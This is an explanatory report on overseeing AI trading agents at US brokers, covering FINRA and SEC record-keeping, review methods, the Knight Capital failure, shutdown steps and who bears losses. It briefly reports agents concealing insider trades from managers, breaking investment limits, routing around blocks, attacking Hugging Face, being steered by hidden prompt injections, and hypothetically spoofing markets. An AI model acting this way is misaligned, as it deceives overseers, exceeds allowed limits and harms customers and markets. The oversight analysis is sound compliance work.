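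The firm must also review emails and other written correspondence about its securities business, which would include the emails its agent sends to clients. The evidence of each review must identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review", so a supervisor can't just click through the agent's emails.

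Principals may delegate parts of this work to unregistered people, but they remain responsible for the result. The rule is unclear on whether they can delegate to a model. FINRA seems to accept that AI can play some part, because its December 2025 report discusses firms that rely on generative AI tools in their supervisory systems. It suggests that these firms address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in their procedures.

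A separate part of the rule requires firms to look for insider trading and manipulation, and to investigate suspicious trades promptly. It covers accounts belonging to the firm, its employees and certain of their relatives, and accounts at the firm for which an employee makes the investment decisions. So it would cover an agent that trades the firm's own money. It doesn't list the account of an ordinary customer who connects her own agent, although the broker still has to review the transactions the broker handles for her.

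FINRA's 2026 oversight report offers points about agents for firms to consider and states that it creates no new legal requirements. Law firms differ on how much FINRA expects. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* overstates FINRA's position when it says FINRA warns that firms must control an agent's unexpected actions as they would control an employee doing comparable work. DLA Piper (2025) reads the report more cautiously, as a sign that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adapted quality control testing.

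FINRA may also change its rules on how firms supervise and review retail communications. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposal to modernise them, partly because of AI, according to Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210 Focusing on Modernizing Supervision and Review* (2026). A firm whose agent writes to customers should check whether the final version affects it.

### Records that the SEC requires

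Two SEC rules determine much of what a broker must record about an agent's orders. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make. Under the text in the eCFR's *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, part of a continuously updated but unofficial online version of US federal regulations, the broker needs a memorandum of every order, whether or not anyone executes it. This must show:

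- the terms of the order and any change or cancellation
- the account, and the employee responsible for it, if there is one
- the times at which the broker received the order and sent it for execution
- the price, if the order was executed
- who entered or accepted the order for the customer, or a note that the customer entered it electronically
- whether the broker or its employee used discretion to place it

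If an agent places an order, changes its price four times and then cancels it, the broker must record all of this even though no shares changed hands.

The rule has no field for an AI agent, so an order from a customer's own agent may look like any other order she entered electronically. Investigators won't be able to tell from the memorandum whether a trade was her idea unless the broker also marks agent orders. If the broker's own agent chooses trades for customers, the broker should probably mark them as discretionary, because the customers haven't selected the trades themselves.

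Under Rule 17a-4, brokers must keep the order memorandum for at least three years and the daily record of trades for at least six, according to the eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*. The three-year period also applies to communications about the firm's business, including internal ones, and to any approvals of them. If an agent drafts an email to a client and an adviser approves it, the firm must therefore keep both the email and the approval. The firm must also keep, for three years, its documentation of any unauthorised access to customer information that it detects and of its response.

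It is less clear whether an employee's prompt to an agent counts as an internal communication. The rule doesn't mention prompts, tool calls or a model's reasoning. A broker could have a perfect record of an order and still be unable to explain why its agent placed it, so these are worth logging even where no rule requires it.

Brokers must store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite or erase or, since the SEC amended its rule, in a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion and allow the broker to recreate the original. A log file that a developer or an agent can edit without trace would meet neither standard. The requirements may change, since the SEC's latest rulemaking agenda includes possible amendments to broker-dealer record-keeping, according to Law360's *SEC's 2026 Agenda Eyes Exec Comp, Recordkeeping Reforms*.

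### Ways to review an agent's work

Suppose an agent does 2,000 tasks a day and gets 20 of them wrong. A person needs two minutes to review a task. A second model that reviews every task catches 75% of the errors but also flags 5% of the correct tasks. These rates are assumptions, though the best privacy filter that Gupta and colleagues tested also removed about three quarters of the improper facts.

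| Method | Human work each day | Bad tasks found each day |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every task | 67 hours | Up to 20 |
| A person reviews a random 5% | 3.3 hours | 1 on average |
| A second model reviews every task, and a person checks what it flags | 3.8 hours | Up to 15 |

Reviewing everything would occupy more than eight people full time. They would miss some errors, because 99% of what they read would be fine and their attention would drift. They would also miss errors that don't show in the result, such as most of the privacy leaks in the tests by Staab and colleagues.

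Random sampling takes little work and gives a fair estimate of the overall failure rate, but it is poor at catching rare disasters. On about 36% of days, a 5% sample would contain none of the 20 bad tasks. If a serious error happens once a week, the sample will include one only every 20 weeks on average. A firm can do better by reviewing every large or irreversible action and sampling the rest.

Automated alerts work within seconds, cost little to run, and can detect an unusual number of orders, a new recipient or repeated attempts to exceed a limit. But each alert detects only what its designer thought of. An alert triggered by ten orders a minute won't detect an agent that sells a customer's whole portfolio in three orders. Someone must also act on the alerts, which no one did at Knight Capital in 2012.

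In the example, the second model finds about 15 times as many bad tasks as random sampling for roughly the same human effort. It still misses five a day, and only 15 of its 114 flags are correct, so the person checking the flags may start to dismiss them. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes, and hidden instructions in the emails and web pages they both read could affect it too. Using a different model should reduce the shared mistakes, but it doesn't remove the risk from hidden instructions, because many attacks work on several models.

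Adding agents doesn't necessarily add oversight. In the insider-trading rerun, teams of agents did worse than single agents, although no team member was assigned to review the others. A reviewer should be explicitly assigned that role. It should also see the whole task, because a large purchase split into small orders can look harmless when each order is reviewed separately.

A firm can sensibly use alerts and a second model to check everything, and have people review the riskiest actions and a small random sample of tasks. The sample should include tasks that nothing flagged, because otherwise the firm can't tell how much the second model misses. Rule 3110 forbids supervisors to supervise their own work, with narrow exceptions for small firms and senior executives. A firm would do well to apply the same principle to its agents.

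### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure on 1 August 2012 is one of the best-documented cases of a firm that couldn't stop its own trading system, though the firm had no AI agents. The details below come from the SEC's settlement order, whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. SMARS still contained the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so that it would stop when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again.

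In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician had to copy the code to eight servers but missed one. Knight didn't require anyone to check the work, and nobody noticed.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails to Knight staff that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, so they missed a chance to find the fault before it cost the firm money.

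When trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth switched on Power Peg, which no longer detected when an order was complete and kept sending more. SMARS made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and about $3.15 billion in unwanted short positions.

Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the system that sent orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

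Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology team tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. This made things worse, because those servers still had Power Peg and began to run it too.

Knight lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading. The SEC (2013) announced that the firm also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges. According to the order, a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster, and technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

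### What carries over to AI agents

The main lesson for supervisors is to stop a malfunctioning agent before looking for the cause. Knight's engineers tried to diagnose their fault while it was costing the firm millions of dollars a minute. A fault in an agent may take longer to diagnose because the agent's behaviour can vary between runs, so waiting for an explanation is even less sensible.

Restoring an earlier version of an agent can also cause errors. Suppose a firm changes a tool so that the quantity field means dollars instead of shares, and rewrites the agent's instructions to match. If it later restores the old instructions but keeps the new tool, an order for 2,000 shares becomes an order for $2,000. The reverse mistake, turning an order for $2,000 into one for 2,000 shares, would be far more expensive. The firm needs to restore the model, instructions and tools together. It should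 also remove tools the agent no longer uses, so that the agent can't call them by mistake.

The comparison with Knight is weaker on speed and visibility. A single agent usually needs seconds for each step, so it couldn't make 1,500 trades a second unless it controlled a faster trading program. But thousands of agents that share a model could react together. A fault at Knight's speed also produces unusual volumes that a simple alarm can catch, while an agent may do its damage with one plausible order or email.

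Unlike Knight's software, an agent can also look for another route when something blocks it, as OpenAI's long-running model did. A supervisor who tells an agent to stop only adds text to its context, which the agent may ignore or lose, so a reliable stop has to take away the agent's access.

### How to shut an agent down

Almazora reports that FINRA's 2027 oversight report suggests clear shutdown authority for agents. In practice, this means one named person on each shift can stop the agent without asking anyone, and a deputy can do so if that person is away. The firm should write down in advance what justifies a stop, such as a 2% loss in a day, any attempt to trade a restricted share, or an email containing another client's data. Software can stop the agent automatically when a measurable condition is met.

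The firm should also practise stopping the agent. If an agent can send ten $50,000 orders a minute, a team that needs 12 minutes to find the right person and switch could let through $6 million of orders. A drill will also show whether staff can take over the agent's work, since stopping an agent that protects the firm against price changes can leave the firm exposed to them.

A shutdown could follow these steps:

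1. **Block new actions.** Revoke the agent's credentials for orders, payments, email and files, and block its connection to the order system. Use controls outside the model and confirm that they worked by checking that no new orders are arriving.

2. **Stop its other work.** Cancel scheduled tasks and automatic retries, and shut down any other agents it has started. A customer who disconnects her own agent from one broker should remember that it may still have access to her bank or to another broker.

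3. **Deal with open orders.** Get the list from the broker's or exchange's records, because the agent's notes may be incomplete. Cancel orders that would increase the risk, but review stop orders and other protective orders one at a time. An order can go through while the cancellation is on its way, so check the final status of each one.

4. **Review the positions.** Compare what the account holds with what the user wanted it to hold. Suppose an agent has bought $1 million of shares and was about to sell index futures to offset a fall in the market. If the shutdown comes between the two trades, a 3% fall costs the firm $30,000, so a trader may need to complete the second trade by hand. Selling everything immediately can add to the loss, especially in thinly traded shares, and may leave a customer with a tax bill.

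5. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs, the context, the agent's memory and its settings before anyone restarts or repairs it. A restart may delete the context, which could be the only record of what the agent had read.

6. **Tell the people affected.** Inform compliance staff at once, and tell customers which trades or disclosures they need to know about. If an outsider or another client may have seen personal information, the deadlines for notifying customers may already be running.

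7. **Restart carefully.** Reproduce the fault in a test, fix it, and repeat the test often enough to show that the fix works. If the agent used to fail one time in ten, about 30 clean runs are needed before the firm can be reasonably confident that the rate has fallen. A second person should check the installation on every server, and the agent should return with low limits and a few customers at first.

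## Working out who bears the loss

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse the trades it has already made. Suppose a customer asks her agent to buy 100 shares at $50 each, and it buys 1,000. By the time she notices, the price has fallen 8%, to $46. The 900 shares she didn't want cost $45,000 and have lost $3,600. That loss could fall on her, on her broker, on the vendor that sold her the agent, or on the developer of the model inside it. (She has also lost $400 on the 100 shares she did want, but nobody else owes her that.)

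Who is at fault depends on how 100 became 1,000:

| What happened | Who seems to be at fault |
|---|---|
| The customer typed an extra zero | The customer |
| The model misread a clear request for 100 shares | The vendor or the model developer |
| The broker filled each order for 100 but reported an error, so the agent placed ten | The broker, and perhaps the vendor |
| A web page contained hidden instructions to buy more | The attacker, who is unlikely to pay |

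The party at fault won't necessarily pay, however, because the customer has probably agreed in advance to bear her agent's mistakes.

### What brokers' terms say

Under the terms of Robinhood's agentic accounts, the customer assumes "all risk for trades executed by AI agents", and Robinhood disclaims responsibility for losses that result from an agent's decisions. Miczulski, in *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, adds that the company treats connected agents as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit. If the model misread the customer's request, she bears the $3,600 loss under these terms. She has a better case if Robinhood's system wrongly reported that her orders had failed, because she can argue that the false reports caused the loss.

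Other companies have similar terms. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) compared the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull, and found that all five put the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Public, for example, makes customers solely responsible for checking an agent's instructions before activating it.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) wouldn't cover the loss either. When a US broker fails, SIPC replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets per customer, according to Finder. The 900 shares have lost value, but they are still in the customer's account.

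A disclaimer can't remove all of a broker's duties. Section 29(a) of the Securities Exchange Act voids any term that waives compliance with the act or its rules, so the market access rule still applies. An order for 1,000 shares at the market price would probably pass the broker's size check, but its duplicate check should catch ten identical orders within a minute. A breach of the rule wouldn't automatically entitle the customer to compensation, but it would help her argue that the broker was careless.

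Her contract with the agent's vendor is separate, and consumer software contracts often cap the vendor's liability at roughly what the customer has paid. If the cap is one year's fees and she pays $20 a month, she could recover at most $240 of the $3,600.

### Why software is not a legal agent

Agency law governs what happens when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. Suppose the customer had asked a human assistant to buy the shares. The assistant's actual authority comes from what she told him, so it covers only 100 shares. But if she had told the broker that he places her orders, the broker could reasonably believe she wanted 1,000. The assistant would then have apparent authority, which would bind her to the whole purchase. She could claim the $3,600 from the assistant, because he disobeyed her.

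An AI agent can't take the assistant's place in that last step. It isn't a legal person, so it can't accept duties to the customer, and she can't sue it. US law generally treats software as a tool of whoever uses it. The official comments to the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law on electronic contracts from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, take this view and add that the user of a tool is normally responsible for its results. The customer therefore remains bound to third parties even when the agent acts against her instructions, and she has to look for a company to sue.

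She can also weaken her case by waiting. If a principal learns of an unauthorised purchase and keeps it, a court may find that she has accepted the purchase. Without such a rule, she could keep a $3,600 profit if the price rose 8% and claim a $3,600 loss if it fell by as much. She should complain as soon as she finds the extra shares, and usually sell them rather than wait for the price to recover.

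### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, two programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing, because the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. So the fact that no person on the customer's side saw the order for 1,000 shares would not by itself mean that she never agreed to it. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* likewise concludes that a consumer purchase made by an AI agent can be valid.

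The drafters even considered a very similar mistake. In their example, a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own system changes the order to 1,000. The act has several rules for such cases:

- If both sides agreed on a procedure to detect errors, and only one followed it, that side can cancel an order that the procedure would have caught. Suppose the customer and a seller had agreed to confirm every order above 500 items by text message. If the seller skipped the message, she could cancel.
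- A person who makes a mistake while dealing with the other side's software can cancel if the software gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must report the mistake promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. A confirmation screen is enough to defeat this claim.
- In other cases, including most errors by the software itself, the parties' contract and the ordinary law of mistake apply.

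None of these rules suits share purchases well. According to the comments to the act, a person can't cancel if what she received has changed in value before she could return it, and share prices change constantly. The act also doesn't cover the part of US commercial law that governs investment securities, so for share purchases it is mainly a guide to how a court might reason.

The law of mistake is unlikely to help either. It rarely lets one side cancel a trade because of its own error unless the other side caused the error, knew of it or had reason to know of it. The seller was a stranger who sold 1,000 shares at a fair price. Exchanges can cancel clearly erroneous trades, but they look mainly at how far the price was from the market, and this trade was made at the market price of $50. The trade will therefore almost certainly stand, and the dispute will be between the customer and the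 companies that supplied her agent and her account.

In a 1999 comment, the drafters also foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and suggested that courts could interpret the statute accordingly.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A company can be liable for what its software tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after his grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

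The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statements. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which handles small claims, said this argument treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

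The decision would be most useful to the customer if her broker supplied the agent and it misreported the trade. Suppose the agent buys 1,000 shares but reports buying 100. When it makes the report, the price has fallen 2%, so she could sell the extra 900 shares at a loss of $900. Because the report is false, she learns the truth only after the price has fallen 8% and the loss has grown to $3,600. She could blame the report for the additional $2,700, but it didn't cause the first $900.

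The Canadian small claims decision doesn't bind US courts. It concerned the airline's own chatbot, so it would only weakly support a claim against a broker whose customer had connected an outside agent. A broker that supplies the agent may still try to deny responsibility for the output. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* for employees testing its built-in agent before release attributed the output to an outside company's model, not to Robinhood. A court might give that more weight than the airline's argument because the testers had agreed to it in a contract, but customers' terms may differ.

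### If the agent had used a card or a bank account

US law gives consumers more protection when they pay for something than when they trade. Suppose the customer had asked the agent to order 100 chairs at $50 each for a wedding, and it ordered 1,000. The extra chairs would cost the same $45,000 as the extra shares, but her rights would depend on how the agent paid.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This arguably includes an agent that exceeded its instructions. However, the customer can dispute a charge for goods that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, so she may get her money back if she refuses the 900 extra chairs. In practice, the shop would then bear the loss, not the card company.

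Regulation E covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It protects a customer if someone takes money without authority and she gets no benefit from it. But it generally doesn't cover transfers by anyone she gave an "access device" to, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer make them. The US consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account, which probably includes the connection she set up for her agent. She would have a strong claim if a thief had stolen her card number and ordered the chairs, but because she gave the agent access herself, the bank can treat the payment as authorised even though she wanted only 100 chairs.

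Lawyers and banks disagree about how clear it is who bears the loss. Goodwin considers the division of risk between customers and banks largely settled, whether the customer gave her credentials to a human or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA) says it is uncertain how the existing rules apply to agents' payments. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (January 2026) warned that banks could unwittingly bear the cost of agents' mistakes, since Regulation E also makes them responsible for incorrect transfers.

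Goodwin's view seems more convincing for the chairs. The bank received a request for $50,000 and sent $50,000, so it made no error of its own. The answer is less clear if hidden instructions on a web page caused the purchase, because the customer gave access to the agent but not to the attacker controlling it.

Customers have less protection for wire transfers and business payments. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment, even if nobody authorised it.

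A bank can't use a contract to take away a consumer's rights under the law behind Regulation E, but the contract's wording can still matter. Robinhood's terms for its agentic credit card make the customer solely responsible for transactions "pursuant to" the instructions she gives her agent. If she told it to buy 100 chairs and it ordered 1,000, she could argue that the order wasn't pursuant to her instructions. She can't make this argument under the terms for share trading, because they cover all trades that agents execute. Regulation E doesn't protect her there either, since it excludes transfers made mainly to buy securities through a regulated broker.

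### Payments in the UK

UK payment rules also depend on the customer's consent, and banks must refund most payments made without it. A customer gives consent in whatever way she and her bank have agreed. If they agreed that her agent could approve payments, the bank can argue that she consented to paying for all 1,000 chairs.

UK Finance's *Agentic AI and Regulatory Challenges* (2025) named liability as one of the areas where regulators most need to provide clarity. Members of UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, didn't know who would be responsible if an agent acting for a customer made a decision that lost the customer money.

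They were also unsure about scams. British banks must reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, but they can refuse if a customer was grossly negligent. If a fake furniture shop deceives an agent, it is unclear whether the customer was grossly negligent in letting it pay without approval. An order for 1,000 chairs from an honest shop isn't a scam, so these rules wouldn't cover it.

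UK Finance asked regulators to discuss these questions with the industry but warned against issuing new guidance too early. It also wanted regulators to consider the responsibilities of the technology companies that offer agents to consumers. Its members have an interest in those companies being held responsible, since they might otherwise have to pay themselves.

### Fraud without a person who intended it

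Buying 900 extra shares by accident isn't fraud. But suppose the agent then tries to recover the $3,600. It places large orders to buy the same shares, planning to cancel them, so that other traders will believe demand is rising and pay more for the 900 it wants to sell. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation.

The main US rule against securities fraud requires scienter, an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Most courts also accept recklessness. If the customer, the broker and the developer all knew nothing about the fake orders, it is hard to say who had the necessary state of mind. In the insider-trading experiments, agents traded on a tip and hid this from their managers. Similar concealment by a human trader would be good evidence of intent.

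In a series of articles on this problem, summarized in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm, argues that securities law depends on attributing conduct to people and assessing what they intended and controlled. The rules on manipulation are especially hard to apply to AI agents because they assume an actor who means to mislead the market. Hall wants Congress to act promptly rather than leave regulators to work out the rules through trial and error in enforcement cases, as they did with cryptocurrency.

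Cameron writes in *The five-day gap* that OpenAI acknowledged in July 2026 that its own models were behind an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Hall asked in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* how regulators could respond to a similar incident in the securities markets, and whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

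The legal scholars Gervais and Nay are less worried. As the law firm Jones Walker describes their argument, courts infer intent from conduct and have never needed direct access to a defendant's thoughts. They also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. A court could likewise infer the purpose of the fake orders from their timing and cancellation.

This reasonably answers what the agent was trying to do, but a court must still decide who is responsible for it. To attribute intent to a company, courts usually start with a person who works there. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* points out that a company's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees. If no employee knew about the spoofing, there may be no intent to attribute to the company.

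Lack of intent matters less in other kinds of cases. The SEC can bring some fraud charges based on negligence, and FINRA can discipline a broker for poor supervision without proving that anyone meant to break the law. Someone who saw the agent place fake orders and then let it trade again might also be reckless.

Contracts can still move the cost to the user. Under the agreement for Robinhood's employee testers, users take full responsibility for manipulation by the agent, "regardless of whether you intended it". This clause could help Robinhood recover its costs from a user, but it wouldn't prove in court that the user intended to deceive anyone.

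### Who should pay

The best argument for making the customer pay is that she controls how much risk the agent can take. She chose it, decided how much money to give it and could have required approval for every trade. She also keeps any profit. If somebody else covered her losses, she would have less reason to be careful. But she can't inspect the model or test it thousands of times, and in this case her instruction was clear, so taking more care in writing "100" wouldn't have helped.

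A broker can prevent some errors much more easily than a customer can. It could ask her to confirm any order ten times larger than her usual one, and it can spread the cost of the errors it misses across all orders. If one agent order in 10,000 caused a $3,600 loss, covering these losses would cost 36 cents an order. But a broker receiving an order from an outside agent can't tell whether the customer wanted 100 shares or 1,000. If it had to refund every unwanted trade, customers could claim that their losing trades were mistakes and keep the gains from profitable ones.

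A limit registered with the broker would largely solve this problem. If the customer had set a maximum of 500 shares per order and the broker accepted 1,000, the broker would have had the information to prevent the loss, and making it pay for the 900 extra shares would be fair. The case for making the broker pay is also stronger when it supplies the agent, because it can then read the original request.

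Only the developer can fix a fault in the model, and one fault could affect thousands of customers who can't each afford to sue. Making the developer pay would give it a reason to find such faults before release. In June, House Democrats asked the SEC whether developers can be held accountable. But the developer may have sold a general-purpose model without knowing anyone would use it to trade. The vendor's instructions, the broker's tools or a web page might have caused the error instead. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that tort law, which covers claims for harm outside a contract, traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and the harmful result.

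Product liability law is also a poor fit for trading losses. US courts often refuse tort claims over a defective product that caused only financial loss. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. People can claim compensation under it for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss like the $3,600.

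The agent's vendor is easier to hold responsible than the model's developer, because the vendor promised the customer a product that would follow her instructions. Goodwin describes the law between users and vendors as unresolved and says each case depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Many disputes will involve details that the user never mentioned. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The share purchase is a simpler case, because the customer specified the number that the agent got wrong. Her main obstacle may be the liability cap in the vendor's contract.

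### Making a claim

US brokers' contracts usually require disputes to go to arbitration. At Robinhood, even the employee testers' agreement relies on the arbitration clause in the standard customer agreement. FINRA runs the main forum for disputes between brokers and customers. For a small claim, one arbitrator usually decides from the documents unless the customer asks for a hearing. Arbitrators don't normally have to explain their decisions, and their awards don't bind later arbitrators, so even many cases about AI agents might do little to settle the law.

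The vendor probably isn't a FINRA member, so the customer may have to bring a separate case against it. The broker can then blame the agent in one case while the vendor blames the broker's tools in the other. A lawyer could easily cost more than the $3,600 in dispute.

The agent's logs would make the customer's claim much easier to prove, and she should also note when she learned of the mistake. If she asked for 100 shares and the agent ordered 1,000, the broker can show that it followed the agent's order. If the agent sent ten orders for 100 shares after ten false error messages, the logs would be evidence that the broker was at fault. Finder reports that Robinhood's support staff can compare a customer's instruction with what her agent did, but she should keep her own copy of the logs. A proposed US law, the AI AGENT Act, would require the agents it covers to keep records of their actions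 and to work under documented, limited permissions that users can withdraw.

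## What financial regulators ask of firms

A customer can claim compensation only after her agent has caused a loss. Financial regulators try to prevent such losses, mostly by applying rules they wrote before AI agents existed. Since late 2025, several regulators have also published documents about agents, but few of these are binding.

A firm can't safely ignore FINRA's non-binding recommendations. Suppose a broker's agent emails one client's holdings to another client, and the broker has no record of the files the agent opened. FINRA couldn't discipline the broker just for ignoring a suggestion to keep detailed logs, but it could bring a case for poor supervision under Rule 3110. The broker would find it harder to call its supervision reasonable if FINRA had publicly recommended keeping those logs.

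### FINRA's seven agent risks

FINRA's December 2025 report listed seven risks of AI agents, and Ruppert repeated them in his January 2026 observations. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Risk | What FINRA is concerned about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent acts without a person's approval | It sells a client's fund overnight, and nobody sees the order until morning |
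| Scope and authority | It goes beyond what the user allowed or intended | It borrows money to buy more shares |
| Auditability and transparency | Its reasoning has too many steps to trace easily | Nobody can tell which of 200 steps led to a trade |
| Data sensitivity | It stores, explores, discloses or misuses confidential information | It attaches the wrong client's tax form to an email |
| Domain knowledge | A general-purpose agent doesn't know the industry well enough | It withdraws from a retirement account and triggers a tax penalty |
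| Rewards and reinforcement | A badly designed reward leads it to harm investors, firms or markets | Its developer rewards it for trading, so it trades too often |
| Risks of all generative AI | Bias, hallucinations and loss of privacy | It invents a client's consent |

Several of the other risks can make an agent exceed its scope or disclose confidential information. For example, when Ling and colleagues set return targets that no permitted trade could reach, models broke an investment limit they had previously followed. After a leak, poor auditability may prevent the firm from finding out whose information was disclosed.

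Ruppert also points out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An adviser's assistant, for example, may know that a client doesn't want her brother to hear about her finances, even if nobody wrote this down.

FINRA doesn't present any of this as rules. It calls its annual report a "resource or library of information for firms", and DLA Piper notes that the steps FINRA lists for agents are ones firms "may want to consider". Ruppert's observations likewise create no new requirements or interpretations of existing ones. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) reported that Ruppert invited firms to describe their approach to agents, and Ruppert wrote that their answers would inform future guidance.

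Firms also have to deal with AI tools they never approved. Debevoise recommends training staff and giving them approved tools, which should reduce unsupervised use. If an adviser connects a personal agent to her work email because the firm offers nothing similar, the firm has no log of what the agent reads and no way to shut it down.

### FINRA's suggestions for 2027

The 2027 oversight report contains more specific suggestions. According to Almazora, FINRA suggested that firms:

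- give agents narrow access to systems
- keep them out of systems for trading, payments and changes to accounts
- log their activity in detail
- decide clearly who may shut them down

FINRA's warning applies to agents "regardless of their specific use case", so a firm shouldn't exempt an agent because its job seems minor.

Taken literally, the second suggestion would rule out agents that execute trades, although Ruppert had listed them in January among the types firms were exploring. It makes more sense as a default, under which a firm would deny every new agent access to these systems, then grant it only where the job requires it and hard limits are in place.

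Account changes can be dangerous as well as trades, because an agent that can replace a client's bank details can redirect her next withdrawal. FINRA has seen a notable increase in account takeovers over the past year. Criminals increasingly use the logins of brokers' employees to get into the platforms of clearing firms, which process trades for other brokers. One such login can open every account that the employee handles, and the criminals use those accounts to push up the prices of small companies' shares. An agent with the same login could reach the same accounts, and an attacker might need only a well-placed prompt injection to exploit that access.

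These suggestions do more to limit unwanted actions than disclosure. Of the four, only narrow access directly reduces what an agent could disclose.

They also fit poorly when a customer connects her own agent. Ruppert's observations, and his reminder that FINRA's rules still apply, concern agents that member firms use. A broker can disconnect a customer's agent, but it can't log the agent's reasoning or decide what else the agent may read. Keeping the agent away from trading would defeat the purpose of the account. The broker must still check orders under Rule 15c3-5 and protect the customer data it holds under Regulation S-P, but neither rule requires it to find out whether the agent is doing what the customer wants.

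### The letter from House Democrats to the SEC

On 23 June 2026, a group of Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee wrote to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, about this gap. According to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026), they asked what protections exist now that retail brokers let agents trade for their customers. They asked 13 questions and requested answers by 31 July.

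The lawmakers asked whether the SEC had consulted the brokers and AI companies before the launch, and whether it had given any of them formal approval or an exemption. They also asked whether it had required or recommended approval procedures, transaction logs, restrictions on the customer data a model can access, or limits on funding, positions and order sizes.

A broker's duties may depend on whether the customer's AI agent comes from the broker or from someone else. For example, Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to put a retail customer's interests ahead of its own when it recommends an investment. If an outside agent buys a very risky fund for a customer who is about to retire, the broker has recommended nothing, so the regulation probably doesn't apply. If the broker supplied the agent and the agent suggested the fund, the suggestion would look much more like a recommendation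 from the broker.

The lawmakers also asked when an agent's developer must register with the SEC. The Investment Advisers Act may already cover some companies, since it generally applies to anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. A vendor that charges $20 a month for an agent that picks shares for each customer could well fit that description, and would then owe its customers a fiduciary duty to act in their interests. The definition is much harder to apply to the developer of a general-purpose model that a customer uses for trading.

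The letter asks whether any rules restrict how AI developers use or sell what they learn about an investor, including her portfolio. The SEC's Regulation S-P covers brokers and advisers, but it doesn't cover an AI company merely because its product can read a brokerage account. When a customer's agent copies her holdings from the broker to the AI company, the information may lose the regulation's protection, though other privacy laws may apply.

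The lawmakers urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal that it had withdrawn in June 2025. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise certain conflicts of interest in technology they use with investors. It could have helped a customer whose broker's agent steered her toward the broker's own funds, but not one whose agent misread 100 shares as 1,000, because that mistake involves no conflict of interest.

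### The SEC chairman's position and SEC examinations

Atkins doesn't think AI needs entirely new rules. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, he argued that the scale is new, because errors and bad actors could spread through the financial system much faster. He said the SEC wouldn't tell firms which models to use. Firms should expect it to look at how they govern their models and whether they can explain them.

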